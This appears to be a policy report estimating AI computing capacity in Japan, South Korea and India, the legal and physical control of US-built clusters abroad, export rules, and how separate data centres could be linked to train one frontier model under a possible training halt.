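SoftBank's next sites are much larger. It bought part of a former Sharp display factory at Sakai, near Osaka, and planned to open a data centre of about 150 MW there during 2026, expandable beyond 250 MW. If all 150 MW powered computing hardware, the site could hold 180,000 H100e with chips as efficient as today's (about 1,200 H100e per megawatt), or 330,000 with the chips Epoch expects in 2028 (about 2,200 per megawatt). Sakai could therefore pass the current-scale bar, but the size of its power connection doesn't show how many chips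 SoftBank has installed. Another site, at Tomakomai in Hokkaido, was due to start at 50 MW and could eventually exceed 300 MW.

The government also pays for smaller clusters. In April 2024, the industry ministry promised five cloud companies up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million), most of it for Sakura Internet. SoftBank received a separate grant. Even if the five companies matched the government's money and spent everything on B300s at $40,000 each, they could buy only about 59,000 H100e. A related programme, GENIAC, helps Japanese developers pay for computing time.

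FugakuNEXT, the successor to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, should start operating around 2030. The research institute RIKEN is developing it with Fujitsu and Nvidia, and the target is more than 600 exaflops (6e20 operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic. That figure assumes the chips can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, a shortcut that training runs rarely use. Without it, the machine would have the equivalent of about 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Scientists in many fields will share the machine, and by 2030 the largest AI training runs will probably need far more computing power than it has.

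### South Korea's 260,000 chips

Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 chips in October 2025. The government, Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get 50,000, and the cloud business of the internet company Naver would get 60,000, according to Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*. If all were Blackwell chips, at 2.5 H100e each, they would total 650,000 H100e, enough for two and a half current-scale runs. But Naver would have only 150,000 H100e and the others 125,000 each, so none could host a current-scale run alone without newer chips.

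About 10,000 chips from the government's share had arrived and were in use by November 2026, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). That month the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had "secured" the equivalent of 21,000 B200s and expected the rest by early 2027. His figure probably includes chips on order, because the 10,000 that have arrived are equivalent to only about 9,000 B200s.

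The early 2027 date is hard to reconcile with other plans. The government's share includes 15,000 chips for a National AI Computing Centre that will not open until 2028. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) describes the full 260,000 as due by 2030. The government's count also excludes the four companies, which are supposed to receive four-fifths of the chips.

The largest working site with a published chip count is in Seoul, where NHN Cloud runs 7,656 B200s, according to 한 (2026), in *[르포] 엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다…NHN클라우드 'AI 심장' 가보니*. These chips provide about 17,600 H100e, 7% of the current-scale bar, so a current-scale training run there would take nearly four years.

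The June purchase should roughly triple the computing power bought under the government's programme. The ministry puts the purchase at 19,000 B200 equivalents, or about 44,000 H100e, but Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the smaller Elice Group are dividing the chips among their own data centres. The 7,688 B300s were due to enter service in stages by the end of 2026, and the 2,016 Vera Rubin chips in the first half of 2027. Naver is redesigning its server rooms at Sejong, in central South Korea, because each Vera Rubin rack uses so much power. It plans to fit 1,008 chips into about 150 square metres and will use direct liquid cooling as standard in rooms built from 2027, according to 강 (2026), in *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*.

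The National AI Computing Centre will be at Haenam, in the far south-west. Construction began in August 2026 on the 2.5 trillion won ($1.9 billion) site, which will have 15,000 chips and a 40 MW grid connection, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder in the company that will run it, alongside public investors and other Korean firms. If all the chips were Blackwells, the centre would have 37,500 H100e, 15% of the bar. Some will be Korean-designed chips, mainly for running finished models, so the training capacity could be lower. The centre is intended for start-ups, small companies, universities and research institutes.

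### The state-backed model competition

South Korea also runs a competition to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and gives them chips, data and money. It planned to give each team about 500 B200 chips at first and raise that to about 1,000 for those that passed its reviews. In January 2026, it kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and eliminated Naver Cloud and the AI business of the games company NCSoft. It added another start-up, Motif Technologies, the following month.

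Eliminating teams lets the ministry give more chips to those that remain. A national programme would have to concentrate its chips in the same way, on a much larger scale, to attempt a frontier run. But 1,000 B200s are equivalent to only about 2,300 H100s, less than 1% of the bar. SK Telecom's first model in the competition, A.X K1, has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2e24 FLOP. A current-scale run uses about 650 times as much compute.

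### Large private sites in South Korea

Naver's Sejong campus has the clearest route to a current-scale run. Naver, the Canadian investor Brookfield and Nvidia have raised its planned capacity from 55 to 200 MW, with about 100,000 Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW*. Those chips would be equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. Naver expects to have 55 MW in 2027 and 200 MW by 2028, according to Lee (2026), in *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm*.

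Telecompaper describes the project as part of South Korea's "sovereign AI infrastructure", but the project's first customer is an American company that serves AI models to users. That contract covers 20 MW, and Naver is negotiating with more than ten other companies. If Naver signs them, the site may have too little capacity left for a Korean developer's frontier run.

SK Group and AWS are building a larger site at Ulsan, an industrial city on the south-east coast. They announced it in 2025 as a 100 MW data centre with about 60,000 chips. In a speech in September 2026, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said an expansion was nearing 900 MW (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). He was still in talks with global technology companies about the plan. The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026), which covers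 the same speech, describes the 900 MW as already under construction, which seems unlikely. The article's estimated cost of 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) would buy only about 160,000 H100e at Colossus 2's prices, which fits the original 100 MW much better.

Ulsan should begin operating in the second half of 2027, but the full expansion has no firm date. With chips as efficient as those Epoch expects in 2028, 900 MW would power about 2 million H100e, as many as Stargate UAE, and the site could finish a next-generation run in about 200 days. SK Telecom aims for 5 GW across the country in stages from 2029, and eventually 15 GW, according to *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout*, a company press release in Thailand Business News.

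Such totals can be unreliable, as an older proposal shows. Epoch's 2025 cluster database lists a 3 GW project in south-western South Korea as "likely", with 5.1 million H100e by 2028. The project's backers expected it to cost up to $35 billion, or about $7,000 per H100e, whereas Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 is $32,000 per H100e.

### India

The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), has brought in more than 38,000 chips. Indian start-ups and researchers pay a subsidised rate of about Rs 65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The chips may total about 40,000 H100e, since most of those in the first bidding round were H100s or H200s. That would be a sixth of the current-scale bar, and the chips are divided among 14 companies.

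A senior official told Business Standard that India did not have enough users for the chips (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage providers to rent them to customers worldwide at higher commercial prices. For the next 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to applicants. Buying in advance makes the chips a safer investment and gives the state a firmer claim on them than hourly subsidies do.

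By August 2026, the mission had granted 237 projects a total of about 9.3 million chip-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 chips could supply that in ten days. If the hours were all on H100s at 30% utilisation, they would provide 2e25 FLOP, or 1.5% of a current-scale run. The total probably excludes the awards for foundation models, because one developer, Sarvam AI, was promised 4,096 H100s for six months, or almost 18 million chip-hours. Even that award would provide only about 3% of a current-scale run.

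Sahdev argues that the mission should spend less on chips, which get cheaper every year regardless of what India does, and more on data in Indian languages. This is sensible advice for building useful local models, but it would not help India host a frontier run, because the largest runs have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen.

Private Indian clusters may soon be larger than anything in the public programme. Yotta, one of the mission's providers, announced in February 2026 that it would install 20,736 B300s (about 52,000 H100e) near Delhi by August. Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, is building a much bigger site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Epoch's older database lists it at 1 GW and 1.1 million H100e in 2027, but Epoch calculated the chip count from the power and guessed the chip type. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said in February that the first 120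 MW would open in the second half of 2026. With today's chips, that would power 144,000 H100e, a little over half of the bar.

The other gigawatt plans depend on American companies. Google said in 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in its Visakhapatnam site. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to take 100 MW from the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, and may expand this to 1 GW. Reliance could choose an Indian developer as a tenant at Jamnagar, but Google and OpenAI have little reason to give up their own capacity.

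### The largest sites compared

The ranges rest on the same assumptions as the estimate for Sakai.

| Site | Expected date | Computing power | Share of the current-scale baseline | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud, Seoul | Running | 17,600 H100e | 7% | Government programmes and cloud customers |
| SoftBank's B200 cluster, Japan | Running | 9,200 | 4% | SoftBank and its customers |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Running | 6,100 | 2% | Researchers and companies |
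| Yotta, near Delhi | Planned for August 2026 | 52,000 | 21% | Cloud customers |
| SoftBank, Sakai, 150 MW | Planned for 2026 | 180,000–330,000 | 72–132% | SoftBank and its customers |
| Reliance, Jamnagar, 1 GW | 2027 in Epoch's older data | 1.1 million | 440% | Reliance and its tenants |
| National AI Computing Centre, South Korea | 2028 | 37,500 | 15% | Start-ups, universities and institutes |
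| Naver, Sejong, 200 MW | 2028 | 240,000–440,000 | 96–176% | Naver and its customers |
| SK and AWS, Ulsan, 900 MW | No firm date | 1.1–2.0 million | 430–790% | AWS and other large companies |
| FugakuNEXT, Japan | About 2030 | 150,000 | 60% | Researchers |

### Dividing a national total

South Korea's government has spread its first 10,104 chips over 215 projects, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The chips total about 20,000 H100e, but the average project gets only 47 of them, or fewer than 100 H100e. A frontier training run at today's scale would take more than 700 years on 47 chips.

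The government allocates the newest chips in even smaller lots. In October 2026, it offered companies and universities free use of 480 B300s for 43 days, with 8 to 32 per project (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장*). This was a trial before a full service in 2027. A project with 32 B300s could perform about 1.8e23 FLOP in that time, roughly 1/7,400 of a current-scale run.

Small allocations are a reasonable way to support research, since most projects need only a few chips, but they make the programme hard to convert into a training cluster. The ministry would have to take chips back from hundreds of users, and the chips would still be in several companies' buildings, without one fast network connecting them.

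Many of the chips also sit idle. Telecompaper reports that only 51.8% of the 10,104 were in use in September. The ministry told 남 and 한 that it had assigned all the chips it owned, but that users might leave them idle between experiments. In a separate scheme, under which the government rents chips from cloud companies, 350 of the 478 assigned in 2026 ran less than half the time.

A shortage of skilled engineers may partly explain the low use. Dividing a model across many chips and keeping them busy takes experience that most small companies and university laboratories lack. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 South Korean AI companies, respondents rated the staff shortage 4.25 out of 5 as a business problem and the computing shortage 3.62. The ministry had not yet explained the low use, and these figures alone are not enough to establish the cause. South Korea nevertheless plans to raise its budget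 for AI computing from 2.08 trillion won in 2026 to 3.85 trillion ($2.9 billion) in 2027. If the government spent the entire 2027 budget on chips at $40,000 each, it could buy about 72,000 B300s, or 180,000 H100e.

### Leverage from memory, materials and equipment

South Korea and Japan make products that Nvidia cannot easily do without. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of this memory limits China's output of AI chips. Micron, an American company, is the only other large supplier. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply it. Ajinomoto, also Japanese, supplies nearly all the insulating film used in the bases that advanced chips are mounted on.

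This position probably helps South Korea get chips. In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Naver and to build a $500 billion commercial relationship with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia invests $1 billion in Naver and strikes $500 billion deal*). Nvidia will need memory from SK for years, so it has good reason to keep SK's other businesses and the South Korean government happy. But the 260,000 promised chips would provide less than 3% of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone, and South Korean buyers have to pay for them.

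The 260,000 chips Nvidia promised South Korea may also be less secure than they look. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and Elon Musk wrote that many of Huang's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Nvidia told the South Korean government that it would deliver all the chips, but an industry official quoted by Nam advised checking whether verbal commitments would lead to deliveries.

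Threatening to withhold supplies would be much harder than asking for priority. SK Hynix and Samsung earn large profits from memory for AI chips, so a government that stopped the sales would hurt its own companies. It would also leave fewer finished chips for everyone, including its own developers. Washington could retaliate, since South Korean and Japanese factories depend on American tools and software. Neither country's ordinary purchases are subject to the licence requirements that the United States imposed on Malaysia and four other countries in November.

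Japan applied a milder form of pressure in 2019 by tightening controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a political dispute. Chip production continued as South Korean companies used their stockpiles, found other suppliers and began making more of the materials at home. High-bandwidth memory would be harder to replace because only three companies make it in large quantities and new factories take years to build.

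South Korea therefore has a better claim on scarce chips than most countries of its size. Japan has a similar but weaker claim because its companies mostly sell to chipmakers rather than to Nvidia. Both countries could use this leverage more effectively to slow the building of someone else's cluster than to get chips for their own. If they joined an agreement to limit frontier training, they could restrict memory and materials for new AI chips anywhere, although chips already installed would keep working.

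## Who controls US-built clusters in other countries

Several of the largest AI sites outside the United States have American tenants, American-owned chips or both. If the leading US labs stopped training, those machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, Portugal and Indonesia. Their fate would depend on who controls the electricity, the passwords, the contracts and the supply of new chips.

### Seven layers of control

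The host state and its electricity companies control the land and power. They can cut off a site's electricity in minutes, although sites with enough diesel generators usually have fuel for a day or two. The company that runs the building controls the cooling and physical access. Without cooling, chips at full load overheat within minutes and shut down.

The operator's engineers hold the administrator passwords, so they can quickly lock out every user and erase the disks, even from another continent. A tenant can stop its own run at any moment but usually has no say over what the next tenant does.

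A chip owner that doesn't run the site acts more slowly, because it has to rely on a contract or a local court. It may also share its rights. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some clusters and that others serve as collateral for loans. If an owner defaulted on such a loan, the lender could end up deciding who used the chips.

Suppliers such as Nvidia can withhold software updates and spare parts, but this would take months or years to matter. The US Commerce Department can refuse an export licence for the next shipment of chips, but withdrawing a licence doesn't switch off chips that are already running.

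The table applies these layers to Stargate UAE, to a site that a US hyperscaler owns and to the cluster of a local company.

| Layer | Stargate UAE | Google's sites in Belgium | Mistral's cluster near Paris | Time to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | UAE authorities | Belgian authorities and grid companies | French authorities and grid companies | Minutes to two days |
| Building | Khazna, part of G42 | Google | Eclairion, a French company | Minutes |
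| Chips | Probably G42 | Google | Mistral, with seven banks as lenders | Weeks or months, through the courts |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Google | Mistral | Minutes |
| Tenancy | OpenAI | Google and its cloud customers | Mistral and its customers | Minutes |
| Software and parts | Mostly Nvidia | Google | Mostly Nvidia | Months or years |
| Export licence | US Commerce Department | None needed | None needed | No direct effect |

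Any one of several parties can stop a training run, but starting a different one requires nearly all of them to cooperate or be replaced. Google controls everything at its Belgian sites except the land and electricity. In Abu Dhabi, local parties control the electricity, the building and probably the chips, while American companies are supposed to hold the passwords. Mistral depends on the United States only for supplies.

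### The UAE's list of approved buyers

US export controls cover Nvidia's chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them and ships them straight to a foreign buyer, because the chips depend on American technology. The UAE has the most detailed terms of any host. Since 10 July 2026, shipments of AI chips to the UAE have needed a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

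| Approved to receive AI chips without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI), with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. G42's November 2025 approval covered only a third of the chips needed for a current-scale run. Now a UAE ministry could import enough chips for a whole run without a licence, if Nvidia agreed to sell them. Anthropic is not on the list. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

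To stay on the list after April, G42 and Core42 must either become US companies or apply again. The rule doesn't define a US company. Days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Selling a minority stake might not be enough to make G42 a US company.

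Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 is one of the main beneficiaries, and the rule sets no security standard for the companies it lists. The approvals of November 2025 did depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the U.S. Department of Commerce did not specify them in its announcement. In the May 2025 agreement, the two governments also promised stronger checks on who uses the computing power.

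Approved companies still have to obey US restrictions on particular users and uses. These now include the November 2026 rule on Chinese tenants, so G42 would need a licence to rent more than about 760 H100e to a Chinese company.

In addition to its security commitments, the UAE promised to build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, the White House said in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that G42 would lead a group of companies investing in both countries. If the UAE keeps that promise, every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should be matched by one in the United States, where US courts and regulators have full control.

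Saudi Arabia has no comparable list, because the July rule covers only the UAE. Humain's November 2025 approval had the same kind of conditions as G42's.

### Rules for other countries

The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips in every country and controlled exports of the parameters of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It would also have set baseline security obligations for pre-approved data centre operators. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements, but the government announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

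No single system has replaced the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally kept the worldwide licence requirement but enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the interim rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the diffusion rule. It restored the older requirements for restricted countries, and added the licences for Malaysia and four other countries and the limits on Chinese tenants abroad.

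France, Britain, Japan and South Korea can therefore generally buy AI chips without a licence, so Washington has no licence to withdraw from Mistral or SoftBank. It would need a new rule to restrict them, but it can write one quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, with 60 days for comments afterwards. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the White House was closely involved.

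The November rule also deleted the diffusion rule's category for model parameters, which removed an obstacle to a US lab copying its newest model to a foreign site. A host that took over a running cluster might get the lab's model as well as the chips, unless the lab had encrypted the model.

The security requirements for foreign data centres used to be more visible. In 2024, BIS extended an existing pre-approval scheme to data centres. Once operators met demanding physical and cyber security standards, suppliers could ship to them under one general authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The 2026 list for the UAE approves named organisations instead of inspected sites. This is simpler for the buyer, but it gives outsiders less evidence about who could copy data from a site or take control of it.

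The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, supports foreign projects but adds few new controls. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with financing and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls.

The UAE rule does not require chips to report their location either. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. This could expose a chip that someone had moved from Abu Dhabi to China, but it would not help against a host who kept the chips in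 Abu Dhabi and used them for a forbidden run.

### How far US law reaches

The CLOUD Act of 2018, often cited in European arguments about American data centres, is a law about evidence. It lets US authorities with a warrant or another valid order make a provider hand over data that it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored. Google would have to hand over data it controls on a server in Belgium, and Microsoft would probably have to hand over its files at Sines, even though Nscale owns the chips. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

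The provider can challenge an order in court, for example because it conflicts with foreign law. The act can also cover foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. It doesn't give anyone the power to start or stop a training run. At most, investigators could use it to get records showing that a run had taken place.

The US government has stronger tools for controlling operations. US companies and citizens must obey US law abroad, and Congress can extend a law to their foreign subsidiaries, as it did with sanctions on Iran. In October 2022, BIS restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China. Within days, US equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the memory maker YMTC.

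A cloud company can act even faster. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara lost its email and other services even though its offices, staff and computers were all in India. It sued Microsoft in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Oracle or OpenAI could cut off access to a foreign cluster in the same way, but a local court might order them to restore it.

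YMTC, by contrast, kept running its factories and continued to expand. The US order had removed the helpers, but YMTC still had the machines.

### What the host state can do

Host governments can use ordinary powers to stop a data centre, but doing so does not give them a working cluster. The Walloon government halted Google's building work near Charleroi over a missing permit, and an electricity regulator could limit a site's supply during a shortage.

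To control a US-built cluster on its territory, a government would have to seize the chips or take control of the company that owns them. Most states can do this in an emergency, and international law generally allows it for a public purpose if the state pays compensation. The Netherlands took a similar step in September 2025, when it used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's largest packaging plant, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The government had legal authority over the head office, but the company couldn't supply its customers without the plant in China.

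The UAE would have a similar problem if it seized Stargate UAE. It would get the building and the chips but lose its supplier. Washington could also freeze Emirati assets in the United States, where UAE investment exceeds $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register. At $40,000 each, the first-phase chips would have cost about $4 billion. Seizing them would be a bad bargain unless the UAE's leaders thought a frontier model was worth far more than its chips, or that relations with Washington had already broken down.

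A European government that took control of a hyperscaler's own site would also have trouble running the machines. Google designs many of its own AI chips, and its servers have security chips that check software signatures at start-up. Belgium, for example, would need Google's software and probably some Google engineers.

### How long seized chips would last

Some people expect seized chips to remain useful for years. An Nvidia chip can start without Nvidia's permission, and the company said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and should never have one. The basic software is already on the machines, and much of the software for training large models is free to download.

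Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how fast chips would fail. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faulty chip memory 72 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so the true loss was probably lower.

If Stargate UAE's first phase lost 9% of its chips a year, it would lose only about 2,500 of its roughly 100,000 chips during a 100-day run. After three years without replacements, it would still have the computing power of about 190,000 H100s, down from 253,000, and a current-scale run would take about 130 days instead of 100.

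Russian airlines have kept seized equipment running without official support. After the 2022 sanctions, they kept more than 400 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Years later, they were still flying most of them, using parts from other planes or from dealers in third countries. A cluster is easier to keep running in one respect, because engineers can leave out a broken chip without endangering anyone.

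The argument that a seized cluster would decay quickly rests on the equipment around the chips. A single leak or failed pump can stop a whole rack, and network equipment needs constant repair. Physical damage would make matters worse. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that services from Amazon's two damaged sites in the UAE were still disrupted in September, six months after Iran's attacks. Amazon had its own engineers and suppliers, which a government that had just seized a cluster would lack.

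Suppliers might also continue to help for a while. In May 2026, BIS let data centres keep servicing Chinese companies' chips, but only "until further notice" and only for "bona fide operators", a term it did not define (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS would be unlikely to give the same permission to a government that had seized American equipment.

The argument that the chips would keep working is stronger for a single run than for a programme lasting several years. The greatest risk to a single run comes in the first weeks, before local engineers have replaced the passwords, repaired any sabotage and learned how the network works. Over several years, falling behind newer clusters matters more than chip failures. The largest site's capacity has been doubling every seven months, so a cluster that was big enough in 2027 would look small by 2030 even if every chip still worked.

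### If US law stops the labs everywhere

If Congress banned US companies from training runs above a certain size anywhere in the world, OpenAI would have to stop such runs in Abu Dhabi on the same day as in Texas, and Oracle could not help anyone else continue them in Abu Dhabi. Google would have to stop them in Belgium, and Microsoft could not use Sines for them.

A US ban would not automatically stop G42, which is currently an Emirati company and would still have the building, the power and probably the chips. If G42 became a US company to keep its export approval, the ban would apply to it too. The UAE could then continue only by giving the chips to another organisation or seizing them, in open defiance of Washington. The April 2027 deadline could therefore do more than anything else in the UAE agreement to extend a US halt to Abu Dhabi.

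Mistral would be outside such a ban, but its clusters have at most a third of the computing power needed for a current-scale training run. Nusajaya in Malaysia would be a larger gap because it has more than enough computing power for such a run, and nobody has publicly identified its tenants or the owner of its chips.

Washington could try to close these gaps through export law. The November rule already covers changes in how a chip is used after it leaves the United States, whoever holds it, but only for Chinese customers. BIS could write a similar rule for training runs above a certain size. Foreign owners might challenge it, and BIS has no inspectors inside most foreign data centres. BIS's main threat would be to refuse future chips, which would matter little to a government that wants only one run.

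An international agreement would work better if the host states joined it. The UAE could enforce a limit at Stargate UAE through its own power company and site staff, regardless of who owned the chips. A halt that covered only American companies would leave the UAE free to decide whether to allow training there. That decision would matter much more in 2028, when the site could be large enough for a next-generation run.

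### If the labs stop voluntarily

A voluntary halt would leave every contract and licence in place. OpenAI would probably still owe rent in Abu Dhabi, though the terms are not public. It could also keep using the chips to serve its existing models, which would leave G42 with no idle cluster to offer.

If OpenAI gave up the lease, G42 would want a new tenant quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would lose almost $400 million a month while empty.

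The other approved US companies would be the easiest tenants to accept. If they had all joined the halt, they might still want the capacity to serve users. G42, Core42 and UAE government agencies could train a model without a new chip licence, but local developers lack the experience, having trained only much smaller models. State-backed research institutes might not count as government agencies, so it is less clear whether they would need a new licence.

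A European or Asian developer could be the most capable tenant left. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the November rule narrows the old position that remote use is not an export, but does not fully overturn it. So a company such as Mistral could probably rent chips already in Abu Dhabi through Core42 or another approved cloud provider. For newly shipped chips, every end user must be on the UAE list, and it is unclear whether a tenant who only logs in counts as an end user. A large Chinese tenant would need a licence.

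Nscale could not seek another customer for the chips at Sines until Microsoft gave up its contract. Microsoft would be more likely to use the chips for its cloud customers, which could include a developer not covered by the halt. Humain would have less to offer. The National reports that an unnamed US customer has reserved 50 MW of its expansion, which would support at most about 110,000 H100e, under half of what a current-scale run needs.

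A lab that wanted its halt to remain effective abroad would therefore do better to keep its leases than to cancel them. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, leasing all 253,000 H100e of Stargate UAE's first phase would cost $3.3 to $6.6 billion a year. OpenAI could recover part of that by serving users, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the halt lasted.

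## Joining several sites into one training run

A host that can't gather 250,000 H100 equivalents in one place may be able to connect several smaller sites and train one model across them. Distance slows such a run mainly because links between cities carry far less data than links inside a building. The host can lay more fibre, which costs little compared with the chips, or use a training method that sends less data.

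### What the sites have to exchange

Chips that share one copy of a model exchange data constantly, and links between cities are usually too slow for this. In a joint run, each site therefore normally keeps a complete copy and trains it on its own share of the text. A large site can easily hold a complete copy, since training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes the memory of only a few thousand H100s.

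The sites still have to average their corrections to every parameter after each step. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the corrections come to 16 terabits, or 2 terabytes. Two sites send each other that much at the same time. If more sites join in a ring, each link still carries only about that amount in each direction, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

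Exchanging data between sites slows a run less when the chips compute for longer between exchanges. Epoch assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of training data. On that assumption, a run on 160 trillion tokens would use batches of about 310 million tokens and take roughly 500,000 steps. If the run lasted 100 days, each step would take about 17 seconds.

Two companies are using dedicated fibre to join data centres. The US cloud company WhiteFiber sells two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). That link runs at 136 terabits per second (Tbps), according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). Microsoft executives told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company is connecting neighbouring sites near Atlanta at 1,000 Tbps.

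The table shows how much of the run the chips would spend waiting if the sites exchanged corrections after every step and did no computing during each exchange.

| Link | Speed | Time per exchange, 1 trillion parameters | Time lost, 1 trillion parameters | Time lost, 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 0.01 Tbps | 27 minutes | 99% | 99.9% |
| Fast leased line | 0.1 Tbps | 160 seconds | 90% | 99% |
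| Modest dedicated link | 10 Tbps | 1.6 seconds | 9% | 48% |
| WhiteFiber, 83 km | 136 Tbps | 0.12 seconds | 0.7% | 6% |
| Microsoft, near Atlanta | 1,000 Tbps | 0.02 seconds | 0.1% | 1% |

Real losses would be somewhat lower, because chips can send the corrections for some layers while still computing others. Signal travel time hardly matters, since light crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

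The network inside one of Google's newest data centres can carry up to 47,000 Tbps between 134,000 chips, according to Google Cloud. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 Tbps.

### What a dedicated link costs

Epoch's worked example is much larger than anything a follower would need at first. It joins 23 sites in the eastern United States, totalling 10 GW, in a 4,800 km ring to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The run uses 5e28 FLOP, two and a half times as much as a next-generation run. Each step takes about 5 seconds. With 6,000 Tbps between neighbouring sites, each data exchange would take 0.22 seconds, and all the exchanges together would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

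A current-scale run needs much less. Two sites 1,000 km apart would need about 190 Tbps to exchange corrections for 10 trillion parameters in 5% of a 17-second step. Four pairs of fibres could carry that. At Epoch's prices, the link would cost about $55 million, almost all of it for digging. The transceivers at each end would add to that, as Epoch's list doesn't appear to include them. But 250,000 H100e would cost about $8 billion at Colossus 2's prices, so the link would still be a very small part of the total cost.

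Money is therefore less of an obstacle to this kind of link than permits, which builders need for every kilometre of new cable, and reliability, since a longer cable has more places to fail. Epoch expects US companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find enough power for them. A follower whose chips are already in several places has more reason to accept these difficulties. The UAE could also still attempt a next-generation run if it spreads its planned campus over several sites and connects them well.

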